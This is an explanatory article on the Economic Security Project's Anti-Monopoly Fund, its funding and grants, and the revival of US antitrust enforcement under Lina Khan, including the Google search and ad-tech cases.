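# The Economic Security Project's anti-monopoly grants and US antitrust under Lina Khan

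## The antitrust dispute and why the Economic Security Project joined it

The Economic Security Project (ESP) is a US advocacy group and grantmaker. It began in December 2016 as a campaign for guaranteed income, regular cash payments that households can spend as they like. In October 2019 it launched the Anti-Monopoly Fund, which pools money for grants to groups that oppose concentrated corporate power. Ideas that those groups promoted later gained support among the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which the legal scholar Lina Khan chaired from 2021 to January 2025. Advocates and officials have since applied the same ideas to artificial intelligence, where a few companies rent out computing power and also sell AI models that compete with their customers' products.

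With the fund, ESP took a side in a long argument over the purpose of the antitrust statutes, which prohibit monopolization, collusion and mergers that harm competition.

### Who enforces the law

The US has three main federal antitrust statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolization and agreements that restrain trade. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the Federal Trade Commission Act of the same year bans "unfair methods of competition."

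The FTC and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) share federal antitrust enforcement. They consult before either opens an investigation, according to the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws, and each has built up expertise in particular industries. Only the DOJ can seek criminal penalties, and it alone handles antitrust in telecommunications, banking, railroads and airlines. The FTC concentrates on sectors where consumers spend heavily, such as health care, food and energy, and on parts of the technology industry.

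The FTC can settle a case through a consent order, in which a company agrees to change its conduct without admitting that it broke the law. If talks fail, the agency can try the case before its own administrative law judge. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, and a company that loses there can appeal to a federal appeals court. The FTC can also ask a federal court to pause a merger while the internal case is pending. The DOJ has no internal tribunal and has to sue in federal court.

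State attorneys general can bring federal antitrust suits on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust laws. Private businesses and individuals file most antitrust suits. They can claim triple damages, according to an FTC fact sheet, but they cannot sue under the FTC Act.

Nearly all of these routes can end before a federal judge. Most of the working law comes from court decisions because the statutes are short and their key phrases are vague. Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, a think tank critical of large technology companies, dates the big change in US policy to the Reagan years. Lynn told Freund (2019), in *Anti-Monopoly Money*, that Congress did not change the laws: "we just changed the philosophy by which we interpret those laws."

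### The consumer welfare standard

The older philosophy focused on market structure. Through the 1960s, judges and officials assumed that a market with a few large sellers would probably work less well than one with many small sellers, and they blocked mergers on that basis. In 1962 the Supreme Court stopped a leading shoe manufacturer from merging with a leading shoe retailer, reasoning that the retailer would shut out rival manufacturers. Khan tells this history in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), the article that made her well known while she was a law student at Yale.

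A group of lawyers and economists based mainly at the University of Chicago attacked the structural view. Robert Bork, the most influential of them, wrote in 1978 that the only legitimate goal of antitrust law was to maximize consumer welfare, and the Supreme Court took up the phrase a year later. Under the resulting consumer welfare standard, courts and agencies judge business conduct and mergers mainly by their effect on consumers, usually through price, output and quality. (Bork meant something odder. He counted a monopoly's owners as consumers too, so money that moved from buyers to a monopolist was not a loss on his accounting. Courts and agencies mostly ignored this and looked at prices.)

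A 1967 Supreme Court decision that the standard's supporters hated best introduces the case for it. Utah Pie, a local maker of frozen pies, held 66.5% of the Salt Lake City market. National competitors came in with lower prices, some below cost, and Utah Pie's share fell to 45.3%. Utah Pie sued, and the Court ruled in its favor. The facts did not all favor the defendants, since one had sent a spy into Utah Pie's plant. Still, the Court had used antitrust law to protect a near-monopolist from cheaper pies, and Bork wrote that it had convicted the defendants, "quite simply, of competing."

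Defenders of the standard argue from cases like this that courts risk punishing the price cuts competition is supposed to produce, because a price cut looks the same whether a company is competing for customers or trying to eliminate its rivals. They say that requiring evidence of harm to consumers keeps judges from protecting weak companies against large efficient ones. It also gives judges something to measure, because economists can estimate an effect on prices, but there is no agreed unit for excessive power. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, defends the standard as imperfect in application but good for the American public.

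The other usual argument for a price test is predictability, which seems weaker. Companies can plan around a price test, but the structural rules of the 1960s were predictable too. Officials routinely blocked acquisitions by companies above a certain market share, the anti-monopoly advocate Stacy Mitchell told Covert (2023) in *Lina Khan's Anti-Monopoly Power*. Predictability is a reason to prefer a price test to an open-ended weighing of many factors, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to a fixed threshold.

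The standard had its sharpest effect on predatory pricing, the practice of selling below cost to drive out rivals. In a 1986 case the Supreme Court wrote that such schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful," since the losses are certain and the later gains are not. On that reasoning, it ruled in 1993 that a plaintiff must show that the company priced below cost and would probably recoup its losses through higher prices later. If a company loses $100 million selling cigarettes below cost, the plaintiff has to show that later overcharges would plausibly bring in that $100 million plus the return the money could have earned in the meantime. Plaintiffs have won very few such cases since.

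### Khan's challenge

Khan came to the subject through Lynn, whose group she had joined after college to document consolidation in markets from book publishing to airlines. The idea for her article came out of that work. She told Covert that she had spent hundreds of hours talking to investors, analysts and businesses that sold on Amazon, and had learned from them how the company exposed the shortcomings of antitrust law. Customers loved Amazon and its prices were low, so there was little to object to under a test based on consumer prices.

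Khan's argument starts with investors. Amazon lost money in each of its first seven years, and through 2013 it had made a profit in only a little over half of its quarters. Its share price kept climbing anyway, at one point to more than 900 times earnings. Jeff Bezos had told shareholders from the start that the company would put growth first. Khan thinks this was sensible because each additional user makes an online platform more useful to the others, and each transaction adds data, so an early lead tends to grow. If one company will probably win the market, losing money for years to become that company is rational, and the Supreme Court's reason for doubting that predatory pricing happens no longer holds.

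Khan argues that the recoupment test is also a poor fit for such a company. With patient investors, the company can wait a decade and then recover its losses on different products, through personalized prices that are hard to detect, or by squeezing suppliers. A plaintiff would struggle to prove any of this at trial. She adds that investors evidently expect a payoff, and that courts in other contexts treat market prices as good information.

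That last point proves less than Khan wants. By figures she cites, Amazon's cloud computing division produced 67% of operating income in one quarter of 2016 on less than a tenth of revenue. Investors may have been paying for future cloud profits rather than for future overcharges on books and diapers. Khan answers in a footnote that she is interested in the earlier losses and in investors' tolerance of them. That is reasonable, but a high share price does not show where the return will come from.

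The second part of the argument is about data, and it matters most for the later debate over AI. Amazon sells its own goods in the same marketplace as independent merchants, so it can see which of their products succeed. Khan describes a merchant who sold up to 100 stuffed-animal pillows a day until Amazon offered the same pillows at the same price and gave its own listing better placement. The merchant's sales dropped to 20 a day. Khan concedes that ordinary shops also copy popular brands, but they mostly see what people buy. Amazon can also see what shoppers search for but don't find, and where they hover the mouse. It had reportedly done something similar in cloud computing, choosing which start-ups to invest in by tracking their growing use of its servers. Her evidence is mostly press reporting and single cases, and she says that information on these practices is limited.

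Low prices can therefore coexist with growing market power, and may even be how a company gains it. An official who waits for prices to rise will act only after the rivals have gone. Khan wants enforcers to look earlier, at barriers to entry, conflicts of interest, control over data, bargaining power and whether one company has become a gatekeeper. She also argues that this is closer to what Congress intended. Prices were stable or falling before the Sherman Act passed in 1890, so high prices alone cannot explain it. Its sponsors also spoke at length about political power.

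Khan proposes either tougher competition law or regulation. Under the first, courts would presume predation when a dominant platform sells below cost, and a platform would count as dominant at perhaps 40% of a line of service, such as cloud computing. A dominant platform also could not enter a market in which it already hosts other sellers, a rule now usually called structural separation. The alternative is to accept that some platforms will be monopolies and regulate them somewhat like railroads, with a duty to serve all customers on equal terms.

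Defenders of the standard have a strong argument that below-cost prices are a sure gain for buyers today, while the harm Khan describes may never arrive. If the company never manages to raise prices, its shareholders have simply subsidized its customers. A presumption of predation would also let competitors sue over low prices, as they could under Utah Pie. *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, a point-by-point response to Khan from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this argument to her own examples. Khan describes Quidsi, an online diaper seller that Amazon fought and later bought, as a rival crippled by sustained losses, while the institute calls the same episode an outbreak of competition.

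Khan would let companies defend a low price by showing a legitimate business reason, such as matching a competitor or launching a new product. Whether that is enough depends on how well judges can tell legitimate reasons from predatory ones, which Bork doubted they could do. The two sides disagree less about Amazon's conduct than about whether it is worse to punish a real bargain or to miss a monopoly until it is too late to undo. Khan cites studies in which mergers approved under the standard led to higher prices, but a defender of the standard can accept those studies and conclude that agencies should apply it more strictly.

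The reply is weaker on data. A shopper gains when Amazon copies a laptop stand and sells it at half the price. But an inventor may then decide not to bring the next product to a marketplace run by a competitor, and a price test would not detect that loss.

### From guaranteed income to monopoly

ESP initially worked on basic income, not antitrust. Its founding co-chairs were Natalie Foster, a specialist in the future of work; Dorian Warren of the Roosevelt Institute; and Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook. They promised $10 million over two years for work on basic income, the Basic Income Earth Network reported. More than 100 people signed the group's statement of belief, including, as the Niskanen Center (2016) noted, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and later the head of OpenAI. In 2017 ESP and the mayor of Stockton, California, announced the first guaranteed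 income pilot that ESP backed.

Hughes publicly took up the issue of monopoly on May 9, 2019, with an essay in The New York Times, *It's Time to Break Up Facebook*. The essay applied to Facebook much of what Khan had written about Amazon, and named her among the scholars "plotting a way forward." Facebook is an even harder case for a test based on prices, because users pay nothing. Hughes argued that they give up their data and attention instead, and that they had nowhere else to go. He estimated that the company took more than 80% of the world's social networking revenue. He described how it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp, blocked the video service Vine from using a tool for finding Facebook friends, and copied Snapchat. Fines did not seem to bother investors. The day after Facebook warned that it might owe the FTC up to $5 billion over privacy, its market value rose by $30 billion.

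Hughes wanted the government to undo the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases, ban further acquisitions for several years, and create an agency to protect privacy and require basic interoperability, so that people could move between networks. Some people argued that only giant companies could afford the data and computing power that AI requires, and that breaking them up would help China, an objection that has since become central to AI policy. Hughes replied that a smaller Facebook would still have billions to invest, that competition would encourage it to do so, and that government could fund research if China pulled ahead. He gave no estimate of what AI development would cost, so his reply did not settle whether a smaller company could afford it.

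Little of this was new to antitrust specialists, except that it came from a Facebook founder, who had left the company a decade earlier and sold his shares in 2012. In *From Moment to Movement*, ESP's own history of the fund, Becky Chao, who directed its anti-monopoly work, calls the essay "a watershed moment" and says the overwhelming response to it showed the need for the fund. This is the organization's view of its own co-founder. Meanwhile, nearly every state attorney general had joined an investigation of Google by October 2019, as The Washington Post's *Facebook co-founder and critic Chris Hughes spearheads a $10 million 'anti-monopoly' fund* (2019) reported, and a similar number were investigating Facebook.

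ESP still had to explain what Facebook had to do with household income. Its sister organization, Economic Security Project Action, said that unreliable work and the concentration of wealth in too few hands threatened the idea that hard work pays off in America. ESP tells donors that it puts cash into people's pockets and keeps corporations out of them. The reasoning seems to be that a cash payment helps less if a hospital chain can raise its charges or a dominant local employer can hold down pay. Hughes told Freund that concentration had harmful effects on prices, wages, new business formation and, worst of all, political debate.

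Only part of that list requires Khan's theory. Any defender of the consumer welfare standard would recognize a hospital merger that raises prices as a violation. Low wages are harder to fit under the standard, because an employer that underpays its workers may also charge low prices. The standard does not cover political influence, which ESP's new backers stressed. Maria Torres-Springer of the Ford Foundation said that corporate power threatened "to drown out the interests of everyday people" and had fed inequality.

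Hughes began sounding out donors that spring. On October 17, 2019, ESP launched the Anti-Monopoly Fund with $10 million in initial commitments and planned to close it in March 2021.

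## How the Anti-Monopoly Fund raised and spent its money

### The donors

Foundations and individual donors committed the fund's initial $10 million. ESP named eight partners in its launch release, *Anti-Monopoly Fund to take on corporate influence and rebuild civic power* (2019): the Ford, Hewlett, Knight and Nathan Cummings foundations, the Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network, Justice Catalyst, and Way to Win, which also funds progressive candidates. The Wallace Global Fund joined within two months, and the Surdna and MacArthur foundations were listed as partners by 2022.

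Omidyar Network, which gave $1 million, was the surprising donor because its founder, Pierre Omidyar, had made a fortune from the online marketplace eBay. Anamitra Deb, who led its work on responsible technology, told Freund that a pooled fund could act as a clearinghouse for groups that would otherwise have to apply to many funders. The foundations also left most decisions about who received money to ESP's staff, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After Pooling Their Money to Take on Corporate Monopoly* (2022).

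At first Ford and Hewlett paid the Hopewell Fund, a Washington charity that served as ESP's fiscal sponsor, rather than ESP itself. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes in money for a project with no tax-exempt status of its own, keeps its accounts and pays its bills. ESP formed its own charity in 2020, but Ford was still paying through Hopewell in April 2021.

Hewlett and Ford both publish their grants. Hewlett gave $650,000 in October 2019 under the title *For Economic Security Project’s Anti-Monopoly Fund* (2019) and the same amount in November 2020 under *For Support Of The Economic Security Project’s Anti-Monopoly Fund* (2020). Ford gave $1 million in October 2019 under *For the Economic Security Project’s Anti-Monopoly Fund* (2019) and another $1 million in April 2021 under the same title (2021). Ford then gave ESP's own charity $975,000 in March 2022 under *For the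 Anti-Monopoly Fund* (2022) and $750,000 in August 2022 under *Core support for the Anti-Monopoly Fund* (2022). Excluding the August grant, Ford, Hewlett and Omidyar Network gave about $5.3 million, roughly half of what the fund had granted by the summer of 2022.

The fund's spending is harder to trace than its fundraising. ESP's charity reported $550,100 in grants for 2021 and $2.68 million for 2022 on its tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2022), but the 2022 total includes grants for guaranteed income and tax credits. The charity's total spending in 2020 was only $103,500, according to the filings collected in ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc*. At least $6.4 million of the fund's grants must therefore have gone through other organizations, presumably Hopewell and ESP's advocacy arm, Economic Security Project Action. The totals that follow are ESP's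 own and cannot be confirmed from the charity's returns.

### What the fund spent

ESP announced a first group of 16 grantees in December 2019 and a second group of 14 in July 2020. The July grants totaled $1,625,000, an average of about $116,000 each. ESP had meant to close the fund in 2021, but the pandemic delayed some of its plans and donors wanted to continue.

Chao reported in *From Moment to Movement* that the fund had spent $11.34 million by the summer of 2022. Of this, $9.74 million went out in 122 grants to 81 individuals and organizations. Grants ranged from $5,000 to $300,000, with a mean of about $80,000. Since some groups received several, the mean per recipient was about $120,000.

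Hughes paid the other $1.6 million, which covered the costs of running the fund and work that ESP did itself. That work included an explainer video and Big Tech Detective, a browser extension that showed users how often ordinary websites relied on the largest technology companies. Because Hughes paid for all this, ESP could tell foundations that all their money went to grantees.

| Purpose | Grants | Share of total | Part from 501(c)(4) money |
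|---|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis and development | $4.16 million | 43% | $1.14 million |
| Organizing | $3.91 million | 40% | $1.72 million |
| Academic research | $1.27 million | 13% | none |
| Narrative and culture | $0.40 million | 4% | $0.08 million |
| All grants | $9.74 million | 100% | $2.94 million |

The last column refers to 501(c)(4), a category in the US tax code. Most charities are 501(c)(3) organizations. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but the charities can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby far more and do some electoral work, but its donors usually get no deduction. ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* lists ESP's advocacy arm as a 501(c)(4). About 30% of the fund's grant money was 501(c)(4) money, and the share was highest in organizing, at 44%.

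Hughes had told Freund that the fund would support researchers, activists and storytellers, and that "we're not the ones to pick the winners." Its grantees included think tanks, a coalition of Amazon's critics, lawyers who sue employers, farmers' groups and a campaign for the right to repair equipment. To ESP's knowledge, 59% of the groups had never received money for anti-monopoly work from the participating foundations.

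The fund also paid for journalism. Bloomberg's *Anti-Monopoly Fund Funnels $1 Million into Antitrust Efforts* listed The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, among the July 2020 grantees. Chao later credited the magazine with influencing decision-makers in Washington. The magazine may have had that influence, but its coverage is poor evidence that the ideas were spreading without the fund's help.

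### What a grant paid for

Chao counts the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group in Washington, among five organizations that the fund helped to launch. It seems safer to say that the fund supported them early. The group opened in early 2020, and ESP named it as a grantee that July, in *Anti-Monopoly Fund announces second round of investments* (2020). Another of the five, the drug-access group PrEP4All, was already accusing the drugmaker Gilead in the press of delaying a safer HIV drug before ESP announced its first grants. ESP may have given earlier money without announcing it.

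The Liberties Project's 2020 grant was for advocacy and campaigns against further consolidation. With the fund's support, it also ran a program to organize small business owners and helped develop policies that states and cities could use. In 2022 it received another $75,000 from ESP's charity. On its tax return, ESP gave only a description of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that polices lenders, as the grant's purpose, so the return is little help in working out how the group used the money.

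The Open Markets Institute, where Khan had worked under Lynn, was well established by the time the fund began. ESP included it in the first round of grants, giving it money for opinion polling (*Anti-Monopoly Fund announces first round of investments*, 2019). The fund also supported the Freedom from Facebook coalition through Open Markets and Demand Progress, the coalition's co-chair. Seven months later, Open Markets received money for research and legal work on the risks of monopoly.

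In 2022 it received $30,000 for a narrower statistical study of workplace injuries. The researchers planned to use confidential government survey data to test whether pressure from large buyers raises injury rates at suppliers that depend on them. Workplace injuries, like low wages, are hard to fit under the consumer welfare standard.

Another established group, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, used its first grant to start an initiative for small businesses. Stacy Mitchell, the institute's co-director, and her colleagues collected independent business owners' stories and organized the owners to support stronger antitrust policy. This gave the movement an answer to the charge that it was hostile to business.

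The study of injuries appears to have come from the fund's call for academic research, which the pandemic had postponed. ESP chose 26 of nearly 80 proposals, with advice from a committee of eight scholars and other experts. The Economic Security Project (2022) announced $750,000 for 41 researchers at 33 institutions, an average of about $29,000 per project. The projects covered law and regulation, workers, innovation, the environment and racial disparities. One examined the link between misinformation and concentrated economic power, and another studied the community power of people facing Amazon at its warehouses. The 2022 tax return also lists a grant to the University of Michigan to study how pricing algorithms affect competition online.

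ESP cited Khan's article on Amazon as an example of scholarship that had changed policy, and it picked projects partly for their likely use to policymakers and organizers. It also complained that powerful corporations were driving and even censoring research. One could make a milder version of that complaint about ESP, an advocacy group that chose research partly for its usefulness to a campaign. The 26 projects it picked are not a neutral sample of what economists and lawyers think about monopoly, although the selection does not make any single finding wrong.

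Rapid-response grants worked on a much shorter timescale. When a House committee met to amend and vote on bills about the largest technology companies, the fund paid groups to generate calls from voters. The Athena Coalition, which campaigns against Amazon, and American Family Voices focused on key committee members. Demand Progress, Fight for the Future and others contacted their own supporters. ESP later funded Our Revolution and the Tech Oversight Project, a new group it backed with Omidyar Network, to press for a vote by the full chamber.

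Chao says the calls were meant to show members of Congress that the public supported action. Members can learn from such calls that some voters care enough to phone, but they learn less about everyone else, because the groups were asking people who had already signed up to call. Chao does not give the amounts or say how many calls the money produced.

### The limits that ESP admitted

The fund made no renewable multi-year grants, though Chao acknowledged that they are key to sustaining a movement, especially for new organizations. The fund was temporary by design, and some of its own income was short-term, including Hewlett's grants, which each lasted 12 months. A group that relied on ESP's money to get through its first year would soon need other funders.

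Few conservative groups took part. Chao wrote that most of the interest came from progressive or center-left organizations, probably because of ESP's networks and reputation. She also blamed the pandemic and political tension for ending attempts to build trust across party lines, and suggested that other groups might be better placed to try.

The pandemic cannot explain much of this, because ESP had already chosen its first 16 grantees in 2019, and none of them was conservative. One was the Museum of Capitalism, whose exhibits imagine a future in which capitalism has fallen. ESP also told applicants that it was especially interested in the racial and gender dynamics of economic concentration. These choices may have been justified, but they would have given a Republican skeptic of Google little reason to apply.

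Narrative work, the smallest part of the portfolio, received $400,000 for projects such as videos, art and a short film about indebted chicken farmers. Chao said the movement still needed a clearer account of the economy it wanted. Opponents had an easier message, since companies could warn that antitrust action would take away products people liked.

Chao told Inside Philanthropy that $10 million "doesn't hold a candle" to the other side's resources, and estimated that the big technology companies had spent more than $210 million on the fight since 2021. She also said that the vast majority of the fund's grants were general support, which groups could spend as they saw fit. This is probably better for grantees than paying for a fixed list of tasks, but it makes a particular grant harder to connect with a result, including any change in government policy.

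### After 2022

Chao said ESP would probably stop making large six-figure grants, in part because foundations were now funding anti-monopoly groups directly, which she counted as a success. The charity's grants for all purposes did fall, from $2.68 million in 2022 to $2.28 million in 2023 and $1.67 million in 2024, according to its tax filings. Spending on pay and benefits rose from $4.3 million to $5.4 million over the same period, so ESP was becoming more of an advocacy group and less of a grantmaker. The filings don't show whether other donors replaced the money its former grantees lost.

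The subject of the work also changed. In November 2023, Ford gave ESP $1 million, partly to explore public options, which are services that government provides or procures and that people can choose alongside private ones. The grant is recorded as *One-time core support for the establishment of a learning community* (2023).

Three months later, *Beyond Monopolies* (Chao 2024) set out a new strategy that gave public options a central place. The plan was to enforce existing law, pass new laws, invest in government's ability to supply basic goods, and build a larger movement. Antitrust law became one tool among many, alongside labor law, tax policy and utility-style rules like those Khan had proposed for platforms. Chao also wanted advocates to train future regulators and to explain to judges the case against the consumer welfare standard.

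Her examples of public options included municipal grocery stores in Illinois and Direct File, a free tax-filing service that the Internal Revenue Service was testing in 12 states. She argued that public providers could serve places that companies find unprofitable and push private providers to improve. A public store in a town with no other grocery store can do only the first, since it has no local competitor to push, and it may need a subsidy for the same reason the chains stayed away. Direct File is the better example of competition, because taxpayers could compare it with services that charge a fee.

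Chao called public narrative "perhaps our biggest strategic challenge" and cited 2018 polling in which people trusted Amazon more than government. That finding is awkward for any campaign against Amazon, and more so for a strategy that asks people to buy groceries from the government.

In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), ESP called public options "the next phase of our antimonopoly portfolio." It reported $804,764 in grants under the heading "Shaping Markets," which covered housing, health care, childcare and public grocery stores. The Anti-Monopoly Fund had been giving out about $3.5 million a year, but that figure includes 501(c)(4) money, unlike the 2024 figure.

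The return lists 37 recipients across all of ESP's programs and describes every grant as general support, so readers can't reliably pick out the anti-monopoly ones. Vanderbilt University received the most, $222,000. The list still included the Roosevelt Institute and ALIGN, a New York labor and community alliance, both of which had received anti-monopoly money earlier. It did not include the American Economic Liberties Project, the Open Markets Institute or the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

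## From advocacy to enforcement under Biden and Khan

President Joe Biden made Khan chair of the FTC in June 2021, twenty months after ESP launched the fund. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had also argued for breaking up Facebook, had joined the White House staff that March to work on competition policy. In November, Jonathan Kanter, a lawyer who had represented Google's opponents for years, became head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division. ESP presents all three appointments as wins that its grantees helped secure.

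### The routes from grants to policy

Several grantees, including Demand Progress, the Revolving Door Project and the American Economic Liberties Project, promoted candidates for government jobs through research, coalition meetings and work with the press. Their slogan was "personnel is policy." According to Chao, they "elevated key champions to positions of power."

The House antitrust subcommittee investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google for 16 months and published a 451-page report in October 2020. Chao names eight people from ESP's network who testified, and says they were there to shape the findings. She also suggests that Congress might never have seen a bill on structural separation without the Athena Coalition and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which organized Amazon workers and small businesses to support the idea.

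In an executive order on July 9, 2021, Biden asked more than a dozen agencies to take 72 actions on competition. (ESP's history dates the order to September 7, probably because someone swapped the day and the month.) Chao says many of the 72 came directly from proposals by people in the network, some of whom had pushed them for over a decade. One close match is the right to repair, the subject of a campaign the fund had paid for. Twelve days after the order, the FTC voted 5–0 to act against manufacturers that illegally stop owners and independent shops from fixing products.

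ESP hoped the academic research it funded would reach officials too. In July 2022, ESP and the Law and Political Economy Project, an academic network it funded, held an online event on anti-monopoly research. Khan and another FTC commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, took part, along with several of the scholars ESP was paying. Nearly 200 people attended.

### How much the fund can claim

Much of this had started before ESP made any anti-monopoly grants. The House opened its investigation in June 2019, four months before the fund's launch. Stacy Mitchell and the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton, two of Chao's eight witnesses, testified that July. Three others appeared on October 1, 2020, five days before the report came out. By then they could have changed very little in it, though some had sent written comments earlier in the year. Another of the eight, David Dinielli, was working for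 Omidyar Network, one of the fund's donors.

Khan influenced the report more directly, because she helped to write it. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, had hired her as a legal fellow in 2018, and the subcommittee's chair, David Cicilline, hired her the following year, according to Covert. Senator Elizabeth Warren had invited Khan to dinner when Khan was still a law student. Biden's advisers would probably have noticed her even without the fund's grantees.

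The appointments also depended on a Democratic victory, as Inside Philanthropy pointed out. Even after the victory, reformers did not expect to get what they wanted. Mitchell told Covert that Biden had become a convert "to the surprise of everyone, especially reformers." Their surprise is at least weak evidence that they did not think they controlled the outcome, though a campaign can succeed without its members noticing.

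The academic grants cannot explain the decisions of 2021, because ESP did not announce the grants until February 2022. Khan's appearance that July shows that ESP could get her attention once she was in office, but not that she did anything differently afterward. One of the program's advisers, the law professor John Newman, left in November 2021 to join the FTC as a deputy director of its competition bureau. ESP had recruited him because he was already an expert in the field, and the FTC presumably hired him for the same reason.

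The foundations behind the fund also paid some of the same groups directly, which makes the effect of ESP's grants even harder to isolate. Comparing the groups ESP funded with similar groups it turned down might have helped. ESP rejected about 50 research proposals, but Chao's history does not cover what happened to them.

The strongest evidence against a large role for the fund is that the first Trump administration brought two of the biggest cases. The DOJ sued Google over search in October 2020, and the FTC sued Facebook that December. ESP's grantees had not promoted the leader of either agency. Concern about the technology companies had become bipartisan, and some form of antitrust revival was under way regardless of who won the election.

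It is still reasonable to make the smaller claim that the fund gave advocacy groups more staff and time when politicians were already becoming interested, and that officials probably found it easier to act because those groups had proposals ready and would defend them in public. The fund most plausibly had influence on issues that few other donors were paying attention to. Chao says larger funders had overlooked the right to repair. In 2022, New York passed a repair law for electronics and Colorado passed one for powered wheelchairs. Even on repair, though, the FTC had held a workshop on restrictions in July 2019 and had sent Congress a report on them two months before Biden's order.

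### The bills in Congress

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six bills that followed from the investigation. The most radical, which passed by 21 votes to 20, would have let the government force a dominant platform to sell any business that gave it a conflict of interest, such as Amazon's own-brand products. ESP had paid groups to generate calls from voters for this committee meeting. With a margin of one vote, a few calls to a wavering member might have mattered, but there is no evidence that they did.

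Neither chamber voted on that bill. A milder one, which would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products over rivals' products, got further. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, did not bring it to the floor before the session ended.

Congress did pass three narrower measures in a December 2022 spending bill. One raised merger filing fees for very large deals and lowered them for small ones. Another made companies disclose subsidies from hostile foreign governments. The third let state attorneys general keep their antitrust suits in the courts where they filed them, and Texas soon used it to bring its advertising case against Google back from New York. None changed what counts as a monopoly or an illegal merger, so Khan and Kanter had to work with the old statutes and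 judges trained on the consumer welfare standard.

### Rules and mergers at the FTC

Khan started with the FTC's power to stop "unfair methods of competition." In 2015, under President Barack Obama, the agency had promised to use this power narrowly, roughly in line with the other antitrust laws. Khan and the other Democratic commissioners withdrew that promise within weeks of her arrival.

Their most ambitious use of the power was a ban on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining or starting a rival business. The Open Markets Institute had petitioned the FTC for such a ban, and Biden's order had encouraged one. When the FTC proposed it in January 2023, it estimated that the ban would raise wages by nearly $300 billion a year. The agency received more than 26,000 comments, including one from a home health aide who could not move to a better-paying agency for six months.

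The commissioners approved the final rule, which grew out of a petition by advocates, by 3 votes to 2 in April 2024. That August a federal judge in Dallas struck it down nationwide before it took effect. The judge ruled that Congress had never given the FTC authority to write binding rules about competition, and that the agency had not justified such a broad ban.

The merger guidelines lasted longer. They tell companies which deals the FTC and DOJ are likely to challenge, and judges often consult them, although they do not have to. To measure concentration, the agencies square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results, so a market with five equal companies scores 2,000. From 2010 they had presumed harm only if a merger raised the score by more than 200 and left it above 2,500. In December 2023 Khan and Kanter lowered those figures to 100 and 1,800, the thresholds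 from the 1980s. A merger between companies with 8% and 7% of a market raises the score by 112, so even that deal could now be presumed harmful if it left the score above 1,800.

The new guidelines also covered harm to workers, serial acquisitions, and purchases of small companies that might have become rivals. These parts rely more on judgment than the numerical test for deals between direct competitors does, so the complaint that Khan made merger law unpredictable applies more to them.

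Khan's best-known defeat was over a merger between companies that mostly did not compete directly. Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, agreed in January 2022 to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard for $69 billion. The FTC argued that Microsoft could withhold Activision's popular Call of Duty games from Sony's PlayStation, or offer Sony a worse version. In July 2023 a federal judge refused to pause the deal. Microsoft had promised to keep the games on PlayStation for ten years, and the judge thought the FTC had not shown that Microsoft would probably break that promise. The companies completed the merger that October, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2025.

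The FTC did better against ordinary mergers between rivals. In late 2024 it persuaded judges to stop the owner of Coach from buying the owner of Michael Kors, and the grocery chain Kroger from buying Albertsons. In the grocery case it also argued that the merger would weaken unions' bargaining power, but the judge blocked the deal because it would reduce competition for shoppers. A defender of the consumer welfare standard could have supported both decisions.

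### The cases against Google, Meta and Amazon

| Case | Filed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google search (DOJ) | October 2020, under Trump | Google lost in 2024; a judge refused a breakup in 2025; both sides have appealed |
| Meta (FTC) | December 2020, under Trump | Meta won in November 2025; the FTC has appealed |
| Google ad technology (DOJ) | January 2023, under Biden | Google lost in April 2025; a judge refused a breakup in September 2026; Google has appealed |
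| Amazon (FTC) | September 2023, under Biden | Trial due to start on March 29, 2027 |

The DOJ handled the two Google cases, so Khan had no authority over them. Kanter's team took the search case to trial and filed the advertising case.

The search case concerned contracts under which Google paid Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan 2026) reports that Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024, after a nine-week trial, that Google had used these contracts to maintain an illegal monopoly. The DOJ then asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to ban the payments.

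Mehta refused both requests in September 2025, in large part because of generative AI. Chatbots had barely come up at the 2023 trial. By the hearing on remedies, they were answering many questions that people used to type into Google, and investors were giving AI companies enough money to bid for default placement themselves. Mehta thought this made a drastic remedy harder to justify. But the order also bars exclusive contracts for Google's own chatbot, Gemini, so that Google can't repeat in AI what it did in search. Google also has to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

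Vaheesan, who works at the Open Markets Institute, an ESP grantee, doubts that AI makes Google's monopoly as precarious as Mehta supposed. One reason for doubt is that Google is itself a leading AI company. In January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini models for a new version of Siri. This suggests that customers can turn to AI without leaving Google, though Gemini may simply have been the best product available. The DOJ and the states have asked an appeals court to stop the payments, as MediaPost reported in *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the same court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it won by competing on the merits. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

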